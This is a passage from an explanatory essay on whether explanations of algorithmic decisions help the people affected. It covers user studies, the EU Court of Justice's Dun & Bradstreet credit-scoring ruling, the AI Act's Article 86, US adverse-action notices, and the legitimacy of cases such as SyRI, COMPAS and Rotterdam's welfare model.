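The explanations shifted attention from the schedule to the advice, but neither acceptance nor confidence changed significantly. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also did not score whether each suggestion should have been accepted, so it cannot show whether reliance was well placed. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule. Checking less would be good if the advice was sound, but it may also make a planner less likely to notice a bad suggestion.

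The same staff also used forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need. Their confidence averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the forecast was a single line, and 3.94 when a shaded band also showed its uncertainty. Many misread the band, so confusion may have caused part of this drop. But no forecast is certain, and a planner who becomes less confident after seeing the uncertainty may be judging the forecast more accurately.

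Professional judgement may affect trust more than any explanation does. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Just Like I Thought* that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and that explanations had no effect on their trust.

### When explanations do help

In some experiments, people given explanations did make better decisions. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, had participants decide 30 applications for asylum or residence permits under Dutch law. Some worked without help. Others received recommendations, either from a machine learning model, with a figure for its certainty, or from rules that they could inspect along with the data. Half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

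| Correct decisions out of 30 (mean) | No algorithm | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Everyone | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

People did best when they could see the rules, whether or not they had experience. Greater trust in the system cannot explain this, because anyone who followed every recommendation would have got only 15 right. Some recommendations were wrong because the data was incorrect, and others because a rule did not fit the circumstances. Someone who can see the rule and the data can check both against the file.

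The visible rules may not fully explain the improvement, however. People also improved with the machine learning model, which was wrong just as often and gave no reasons. Its certainty figures may have helped, or any second opinion may have made people look again. Experience also mattered more than the type of algorithm, although the experienced group included international students who had once applied for a Dutch visa. Most participants were students rather than civil servants, and even the experienced ones missed some errors.

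Interval counterfactuals, a newer attempt at a more useful explanation, give ranges instead of single values. For instance, the loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her with any income from €3,000 to €3,300 a month and any tenure from five to seven years. She would then know that approval does not depend on one exact combination.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested interval counterfactuals with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. Each person received interval counterfactuals, ordinary counterfactuals, feature attributions or no explanation. The experiment had three stages:

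1. People saw the model's prediction, with any explanation, and estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer than those with no explanation.
2. People estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing it. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
3. People chose whether to leave each estimate to the model or make it themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group with no explanation, but not when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features.

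Only the group shown interval counterfactuals did significantly better than people with no explanation, and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so Röber and colleagues overstate the result when they describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior. The results also do not fit the assumed chain well, because people relied on the model more without being any better at predicting what it would do. The extra reliance was probably useful, since people generally made larger errors when they trusted their own estimates. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the trust was warranted, because they did not vary the model's accuracy.

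*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made remote diagnosis more accurate, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people more willing to follow advice also makes them more accurate. The result is good evidence that explanations can overcome unwarranted distrust, but the study did not test whether they help people catch the AI's mistakes.

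### Making an answer cheap to check

Explanations are most likely to improve reliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Suppose the loan officer learns that the formula counted a missed payment in March. She can look at the customer's account, find that the payment arrived on time, and correct the mistake in a minute. The attribution of −5 for missed payments would only show her how the formula treated the entry. To check the entry, she needs to know which payment it refers to and have access to the account.

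Some answers are hard to check even with an explanation. No record available today shows whether a customer will repay a loan over the next five years. An explanation can help a loan officer catch a wrong figure in the file, but it cannot show whether the forecast is right. To judge the forecast, she needs to know how often the formula has been right about similar customers.

Checking also takes effort, and people may skip it when an answer looks well explained. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own judgement before showing them the model's, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. The first two suggestions draw on their experiments, but they had not tested the third. Sunny interviewed seven people who used a mock loan system, and several wanted to question it or try different inputs. One noticed that it accepted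 an income of 30,000 and refused one of 25,000. Trying different inputs lets people test a system for themselves, although a consistently biased system would pass this test.

A bank can test whether its explanations work by giving its loan officers old applications whose outcomes it knows, including some that the formula got wrong. Half of the officers would see explanations with the scores, and half would see only the scores. The bank would then compare how often each group follows right recommendations and how often it follows wrong ones. If both rates are higher in the group that saw explanations, the explanations have made officers trust the formula more without making them better at judging when it is right. Past loans allow only a partial test, because the bank never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid.

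## What the law requires an explanation to do

A law that requires an explanation also has to specify whom it is for and what that person should be able to do with it. A loan officer who doubts a score can open the applicant's file, but the applicant sees only what the bank chooses or is legally required to tell her.

In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person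 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, a question the EU's highest court was able to address in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

### The €10 phone contract

In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything further because of a trade secret.

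The company had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. Knowing that the weights were equal explains very little, even if it is true. Suppose a scoring system converts age, sex and address into values from 0 to 100 and averages them. A person with values of 90, 90 and 0 scores 60, and so does a person with three values of 60. Both would be told that their data had equal weight, but the first would not learn that a single item had lowered her score.

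The information CK received also seemed to contradict the decision. It showed that she had very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

Winning in court did not get her an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her request on the ground that the company had disclosed enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the city before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

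- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the rest.

In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much.

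### What the court decided

The first of two operative paragraphs in the ruling of 27 February 2025 says that a person can require the organisation that controls her data to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using that data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

The court derived this standard largely from the purpose of the right. It held that, for automated decisions, the information mainly serves to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. This resembles van Fraassen's view that an explanation has to answer somebody's question, except that the law sets in advance which question matters most.

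Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments support the court's view, since the people who saw all eight of a model's weights were the worst at guessing its predictions. But the court objected to the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so a bank with a three-term formula can still publish it alongside a plain account of what it does. Banks must provide an explanation even when their models are complicated.

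The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can be short and tell her something about her own case without revealing the whole model. Yet a counterfactual that is useful for a new application may be useless for challenging a decision. In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example, the bank could use one to conceal the role of age. The judgment makes such concealment harder, because people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used the data. The bank would therefore have to mention age, although it could still make it hard to notice by including it in a list of twenty inputs.

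The second operative paragraph deals with trade secrets and other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that considers information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice left the dispute, including what CK should receive, to the court in Vienna.

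### How to tell whether an explanation is true

The words "actually applied" mean that a company fails its duty if it describes a procedure it did not use. CK noticed a problem only because her explanation pointed to the opposite result. A false explanation that is consistent with the result is much harder to detect.

Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant its formula, and she checks it: 30 + 8 − 10 = 28, which is the score in her letter. Now suppose the bank really ignores time in the job and uses this formula instead:

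Score = monthly income in hundreds of euros − 2 × payments missed in the past year

This also gives her 28 points, so her own case cannot reveal the deception. Other people's cases can.

| Case | Score under the stated formula | Score under the formula in use |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | 28 | 28 |
| Colleague with five years in his job | 40 | 28 |
| Applicant last year | 40 | 36 |

The expert's list of scores would serve this purpose, because each additional case is a test that a false explanation might fail. For the test to work, the list has to show each person's inputs as well as their score, and the cases have to vary. If every customer on the list had been in their job for two years and missed one payment, their scores would fit both formulas, whatever they earned. The company should not choose the cases, and the scores must be the ones it used at the time, because it could recalculate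 old scores with the formula it claims to use.

Such a list would contain other people's personal data, and removing their names may not hide who they are if the list still shows their birth dates and addresses. The Vienna court therefore asked whether the company could give the data only to an authority or court, which would check the explanation independently. The Court of Justice agreed that protected information should go to an authority or court, but described that body's task as deciding how much the person may see. The Court of Justice did not tell that body to rerun the scores, and did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. On the contradiction in CK's information, it held that she could see the credit profile the company had actually used, and that the company had to explain how it had arrived at that profile.

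An authority could go further, because the GDPR empowers supervisory authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work. It could run the stored model on the applicant's data and on a random sample of other cases, then tell her whether the results match the explanation. It could test a counterfactual even on a model nobody can read, by entering an income of €4,200 and seeing whether the model approves her. Testing attributions takes more work because the authority also needs the baseline and the method. These checks would protect other customers and the bank's secrets, and the applicant would not need to be good at arithmetic. But they would depend on the authority's diligence, which CK's experience with the City of Vienna shows people cannot take for granted.

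### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing. If a loan officer reviews the score before refusing a loan, the bank can argue that she made the decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The bank can still make the argument when the officer's own judgement plays a real part.

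Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers many of these cases. It applies to most of the high-risk systems in the law's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, education and credit. The table uses the GDPR articles quoted in the judgment and the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
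|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Solely automated ones that use personal data | Those an organisation takes on the basis of a listed system's output, even if a person decides |
| What effect must they have? | Legal or similarly significant | The same, in a way the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What must the organisation explain? | The procedure and principles it applied to her data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
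| What can she do next? | Contest the decision and, in most cases, demand human intervention | Article 86 itself adds no right to contest |

A faithful explanation of the score would only partly satisfy Article 86. The bank would also have to explain how the loan officer used the score, for instance whether she could have overruled it. Applicants often need this information most, and no XAI method can supply it. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

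In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, argues that the standard from CK's case should also apply to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and protect fundamental rights. It wants official guidelines under which explanations would let people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. The link to complaints is sensible, because an explanation doesn't protect people if they can't act on it. But few applicants could judge from a letter whether a bank had validated its model properly, and a regulator that receives the complaint is much better able to find out.

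### Whether the right already applies

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation in Article 86 and for most duties concerning high-risk systems. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties. For Annex III systems, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a plain reading the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

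It is unclear from the wording whether Article 86 will apply to any systems in practice before December 2027. A bank could argue that it will not, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

The law also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers new copies of an old design. If it extends to Article 86, a bank could keep an unchanged credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

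The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), could make automated decisions the default in areas such as credit. They would also let organisations refuse data requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could affect people who need an explanation for an employment dispute. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers, according to a caption on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page.

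EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. In mid-November the amendments were still proposals, so the existing Articles 15 and 22 continued to apply.

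### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must send an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants where they fall short, so recourse was one of their original purposes.

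The duty to give specific reasons under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so the European dispute over what counts as solely automated does not arise. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender cannot escape this duty by using a model too complex to explain. The circular is only guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but the duty itself comes from the Act.

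An adverse-action notice can tell an applicant much less than the explanation CK won. Regulation B's official commentary does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against her, and it says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. A lender could give "length of employment" as a sufficient reason without saying how many years she needs.

The commentary suggests that a lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. Suppose that the bank's customers who only just passed have, on average, an income of €3,300 a month, three years in their jobs and half a missed payment, which gives them 40 points.

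| Factor | Points below all applicants | Points below those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 5 | 3 |
| Years in current job | 8 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 12 |

The main reason is her time in the job under one method and her missed payment under the other. The comparison with borderline customers seems more useful to her, because its points add up to the 12 she lacked. But the commentary allows either method, and the bank doesn't have to tell her in the notice which one it used.

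### What the rules leave to the organisation

European law is vaguer about comparisons. The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying a person's data implies a contrast between refusal and approval, but it does not specify which data to vary. Article 86 does not define the "main elements" of a decision either. The bank can therefore choose whether to tell the applicant about her income or her tenure, as long as its explanation is otherwise adequate.

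The GDPR requires plain language, particularly for children, and one of its introductory recitals recommends visual aids where appropriate, but it sets no test of whether a particular recipient has understood. Xuan and colleagues found that an explanation can seem easy to understand and still mislead, so a regulator that only checks whether a letter reads well could approve one that most recipients misinterpret. The regulator would learn more by asking a sample of applicants what they would conclude from the letter.

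The duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" also concerns the decision already made, so if the bank has since retrained its model, it must explain the old one. But the ruling does not oblige the bank to warn the applicant when a new model makes the counterfactual it gave her useless. She could follow the bank's explanation for three years and still not qualify, even if the bank lawfully explained both decisions.

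## Why explained decisions can still lack legitimacy

The loan applicant could receive a lawful and accurate explanation, understand all of it, and still think the bank had no right to decide her case that way. Public authorities are especially open to this objection because citizens cannot choose a different authority and often disagree about what an authority should try to achieve.

### What makes a decision legitimate

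A decision is normatively legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it. It has perceived legitimacy if they do accept it as rightful, whatever their reasons. For example, an honest vote count that the losing side refuses to believe has only normative legitimacy, while a rigged count that nobody suspects has only perceived legitimacy.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a system can lack perceived legitimacy however well it works. Social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules. Meta created an Oversight Board, which works much like a court and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such procedures can legitimise how a company moderates posts, but not its power to do so.

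*Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) distinguishes between the input, throughput and output legitimacy of governments. Suppose a city uses the bank's formula to decide which residents in debt receive a low-interest loan.

- **Input legitimacy** concerns who decides. Did elected councillors choose the formula, or did a software company?
- **Throughput legitimacy** concerns how they decide. Does the city treat everyone's application in the same way, and does it listen to objections?
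- **Output legitimacy** concerns the results. Do the loans get residents out of debt?

An explanation of one resident's score mostly concerns throughput, meaning how the decision was made. It can show that the city followed the formula, but not who chose the formula or whether the loans did any good.

### Problems that people define differently

Deciding who gets the city's loans is a small example of a wicked problem, in which facts are ambiguous and values conflict. One councillor wants to lend to people who will repay, so that the city can lend the money again. Another wants to help people who have fallen on hard times. The facts do not settle this disagreement, because two years in a job may mean that a resident keeps quitting or that the local factory closed.

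Suppose the city refuses a resident with the same figures as the applicant and explains that her short time in the job put her eight points below the average. Both councillors accept that this is true. The first thinks the refusal is a sensible precaution, while the second thinks the formula penalises the people the loans are meant for. More detail about the formula would not narrow their disagreement, because they already agree on what it does. They disagree about what the city should try to predict and whom it should help, and an explanation of the model starts from the city's existing answers to both questions.

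The city can explain its loan formula perfectly, because the formula is exact even though the purpose of the loans is disputed. De Bruijn and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can explain something ambiguous. Explaining the formula can settle some arguments and start others. If the second councillor had believed that the formula used people's postcodes, seeing it would correct her, but residents who never knew that job tenure counted may object once they find out.

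### Politicisation and impact

De Bruijn and colleagues use two features of a decision to predict how the public will react to an explanation of it. The first is politicisation, the likelihood of conflict over the decision, which is high for subjects such as immigration and abortion. The second is impact, or how much the decision affects people's lives.

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
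| **Low politicisation** | Few people want an explanation, and simple rules may do the job without AI | People accept decisions more easily, but those who lose out may complain |
| **High politicisation** | People are suspicious even of minor decisions | People distrust the explanation, and it provokes conflict |

A speeding fine is an example of a low-impact decision. If nobody is arguing about traffic policy, few drivers will care how the software works. In a politicised setting, people can see the same kind of decision as part of a larger issue and start to treat it as important. A subsidy for a company has a high impact but may attract little attention. But if the authority refuses it, the company has a motive to argue publicly that the whole scheme is broken.

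On this account, decisions therefore tend to become highly politicised and high-impact. People will then find a reason to distrust any explanation, however good. De Bruijn and colleagues place their three cases in this part of the grid and suggest that some may have started elsewhere in it.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The cases were chosen because explanation had failed in them, so they could hardly have ended up anywhere else on the grid, and their starting positions are not documented. The grid also fails to separate actual impact from perceived impact. A fine costs the driver the same before and after a political row, which changes only people's opinion of it. A fairer test would follow a random sample of government algorithms from the start. The Dutch government's public register, which listed 674 algorithms by the end of 2024, would be a good source.

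### SyRI and the British visa tool

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined personal data from several public agencies to look for welfare fraud. According to de Bruijn and colleagues, it flagged entire neighbourhoods as suspicious, for instance because residents had low incomes and expensive cars. They argue that officials could have explained how the system selected people, and that the public objected anyway because it treated everyone as a potential suspect.

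The Hague District Court struck down the law behind SyRI on 5 February 2020. As Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, the court based its ruling on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance with privacy, partly because the state had kept the risk model secret, so outsiders could not see or check how SyRI worked.

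The judgment therefore only partly supports de Bruijn and colleagues. The public objected mainly to the policy of searching for suspects among people who had done nothing to attract suspicion. But opacity was central to the legal case, and the government would have been in a stronger position if it had published the model. Error played a smaller part, because outsiders could not measure how often SyRI was wrong.

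The British Home Office used a tool to decide which visa applications needed closer scrutiny, partly based on nationality. Critics described the result as "speedy boarding for white people". The Home Office replied that caseworkers made the final decisions. It stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on a legal challenge.

Critics objected mainly to the policy of examining some visa applicants more closely because of where they came from. A faithful explanation would have confirmed to those applicants that this was happening. De Bruijn and colleagues add that people may accept each decision and still reject the pattern. An applicant who got her visa after waiting three extra weeks has little to appeal against, and faster processing for some nationalities only becomes visible when somebody compares thousands of applications.

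### COMPAS and two kinds of equality

Defendants have attacked COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, for its secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he could not challenge his score because he was not allowed to see how it was calculated. The court let judges keep using COMPAS as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine the sentence.

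The better-known dispute is about race, which is not one of the tool's inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. The invented figures below, with 100 defendants in each group, show how both statements can be true.

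| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffended | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, reoffended | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, had been rated high risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

A high-risk rating means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in either group, but people who will not reoffend are three times as likely to get that rating in group A as in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both what a rating means and how often people who will not reoffend are rated high-risk, so somebody has to choose between them.

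The two sides can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which errors matter most, which is a question of policy. The facts are ambiguous too, because arrest records show whom the police caught, which may differ from who committed crimes. Rudin's three-rule alternative would end the secrecy, but its errors could still fall more heavily on one group.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

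Dutch municipalities have to check periodically whether people on social assistance are still entitled to it. Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose whom to re-examine, and the model triggered 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. The five most important of its 315 inputs included the recipient's age and number of missed appointments.

People objected to the model's opacity, its errors and the policy behind it. In 2021 the city's audit office found that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole system and that the city was not open enough with recipients. The city abandoned the model that year. In 2023 journalists led by Lighthouse Reports used the model's code and training data to show that it performed poorly and disproportionately selected vulnerable people, such as single mothers. Others questioned whether a city should use algorithms to watch its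 poorest residents at all.

Buszydlik and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used public documents to map how the whole system worked, including its staff and procedures. They identified five hazards and asked whether even ideal explanations could have reduced each one.

| Hazard | How it could arise in Rotterdam | Could explanations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Some inputs were unsuitable for profiling, and past choices by officials may have skewed the training data | Not enough, because choosing suitable data is mainly an administrative task |
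| Misread results | Staff could not see why the model had picked someone, so they could not object | Yes |
| Weak transparency | The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them | No, because the city first has to decide to tell them |
| Unreliable complaints | People who live on benefits may be afraid to complain, or unable to argue with a model | Yes |
| Poor feedback | The model could pick the same person again after an investigation had cleared her | No, because the city has to change the model or limit repeat investigations |

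Even where explanations could help, the model's size made them hard to use. One method produced counterfactuals that changed up to 70 inputs, which no recipient could act on. Staff who wanted to check for bias would have had to consider 49,455 pairs of inputs, and it took a combination of about five inputs to define the single mothers whom the model singled out.

An interpretable model would have left several of the major hazards in place. This finding is a judgement about possible harms and was not tested with staff or recipients. Two of the five hazards also may not account for two-fifths of the harm. Still, the analysis identifies concrete failures that no explanation of the model could have fixed, such as the city investigating a woman a second time after it had already cleared her.

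The Rotterdam case also gives reason to doubt that decisions become controversial simply because of their impact. The journalists contacted dozens of European cities, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Cities that refused may have had worse systems and escaped criticism. Whether a system becomes controversial may therefore depend more on the city's openness to scrutiny than on how much the system deserves it.

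### Do reasons make decisions seem fairer?

In experiments, people generally react better to a decision when it is explained. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, had 4,250 people in Germany read official letters to an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another reception centre, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Each letter either was signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the decision's fairness on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

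| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones overall. Reasons specific to the case raised fairness ratings the most, and raised them more for automated decisions than for human ones. The gap was at least 0.47 points when the letter gave no reason or only a general one, but about 0.2 points when it gave specific reasons.

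In the experiment, stating that a decision followed the applicable regulations raised the rating by at least 0.3 points. This statement gives the recipient no information, because every official decision is supposed to follow the regulations. Participants also could not check any of the reasons, so a false one would presumably have had the same effect. An explanation can therefore make a decision seem fairer without changing whether people have good reason to accept it.

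A specific reason raised ratings by 1.46 points for the daycare place, 0.96 for the master's degree and only 0.63 for the asylum seeker's transfer. Explanations may therefore help less when the subject is politicised, but here they still helped and did not provoke hostility. The scenarios also differed in other ways. Participants were judging a letter to a stranger, and an angry applicant or a campaigner might react differently.

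Studies of trust, which is related to legitimacy but distinct from it, point in a similar direction. Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), tested two aspects of transparency, namely whether outsiders could access an algorithm and whether the authority explained its decision. The two scenarios were a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to the human official, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

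*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China and again found that explanation increased trust. This time access to the algorithm mattered too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. Publishing an algorithm may reassure people that somebody could check it, even if few of them will read it.

The content of an explanation may matter less for trust than whether an authority offers one. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, and concludes that explanations of any form strengthened trust in police recommendations. The researchers suggest that people respond to the effort to explain. An authority could therefore gain trust by offering explanations even if it is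 dishonest.

Human involvement can affect how legitimate a decision seems even more than reasons do. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the difference, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. The difference disappeared among white and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals.

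Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. The Home Office had defended its visa tool by pointing to such oversight. An authority that cares only about perceptions could have an official click "approve" instead of writing good explanations.

People on the losing side are the hardest to satisfy. *AI and Collective Decisions*, a 2026 study of legitimacy and losers' consent, interviewed people who had taken part in group decisions. Their willingness to abide by an outcome depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. One wanted only "a sentence or two" about why a proposal had failed. But another was content when a proposal passed and questioned the legitimacy of the process when one failed.

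### Who gets the blame

Explanations may also affect whom people hold responsible for a decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can shift blame away from developers.

An explanation can make the algorithm itself seem to deserve blame, because people blame others partly for acting on bad reasons and the explanation appears to give the algorithm's reasons. It can also make the affected person look responsible. A counterfactual explanation seems to give her control over the outcome, and people expect those who have control to use it. Often she has no such control, for example when a bank tells her to offer collateral that she does not have. Developers can exploit both effects because they usually decide what the explanation contains.

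Suppose the bank tells the applicant that five years in her job would have been enough, and she leaves after three. It now looks as if she threw away her chance, although the bank decided to count job tenure. Advice to benefit recipients in Rotterdam carries a similar risk. Buszydlik and colleagues suggest that telling recipients how to lower their risk scores could help them, since they can reasonably be expected to attend appointments. But such advice would also make them responsible for easing the city's suspicions, even if they had missed appointments because they were ill.

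Lima and colleagues did not run an experiment to test their argument. They cite evidence that people blame AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blame judges, but this does not show that an explanation increases the blame or shifts any of it to the defendant.

One result from Henning and Langenbach suggests that people can resist an explanation that shifts blame onto the person refused. In the daycare scenario, one letter told the mother that the centres she had chosen had no room. Another told her that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. Participants rated the second letter as less fair. They would probably have found the refusal fairer if the letter had persuaded them that she was to blame. However, ratings of the two kinds of letter did not differ significantly in the other scenarios, and Henning and Langenbach did not ask participants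 whom they blamed.

Withholding explanations would not solve the problem. Lima and colleagues point out that American employment law already requires people who allege deliberate discrimination to prove it, and they fear that explanations would add to the pressure to do so. But a worker with no explanation has the same burden of proof and less evidence. It would be better for the explanation to include who chose the rule. If a resident is told that "the council decided that time in a job should count", it is much harder to treat the refusal as the resident's own doing.

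### Whether people ask more of machines than of officials

Human officials can't show anyone the inner workings of their decisions either. An official may sincerely write that she refused a loan because of a missed payment, when the real reason was that she disliked the applicant. Some philosophers therefore argue that it is a double standard to accept a few sentences of practical reasons from an official but demand more from an AI system. They think it would be a mistake to reject an accurate model because nobody can trace its calculations.

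People seem to apply a double standard for transparency. In three experiments described in the supplement to *The Human Black-Box*, participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The paper attributes this to the illusion that we understand human decisions better than we do.

The argument works well against demands for full technical disclosure, which few recipients could use anyway. It is less convincing as a reason to expect no more of a model than of an official. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for two kinds of situation, and the city's loans suggest other reasons for one. A prejudiced official affects only the cases she handles, but a flawed formula affects every resident who applies. An official can also listen when someone explains that the factory closed, and her manager can ask her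 to justify herself. The formula has no input for factory closures, so a resident can raise the closure only if the city provides a person to hear it.

Equal treatment could also mean expecting officials to explain their decisions better. In the German experiment, specific reasons raised the fairness ratings of human decisions by about 0.8 points. An automated letter with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's letter with none. An authority that explains only its automated decisions could easily make its officials' decisions seem fairer by giving specific reasons for those too.

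Some of Rotterdam's alternatives to the model were no more transparent. The city had also chosen people at random, relied on officials' judgement, and followed up tips from other residents. A neighbour's motive for reporting someone can be as hard to discover as how a model works. Random selection is by far the easiest to explain, because the letter only has to say that the recipient was picked at random, as everyone is about once every six years. If a better model could find more fraud than random selection, the people of Rotterdam would have to decide whether treating everyone on benefits alike was worth letting that extra fraud go undetected.

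## Proposals to redesign or replace explanations

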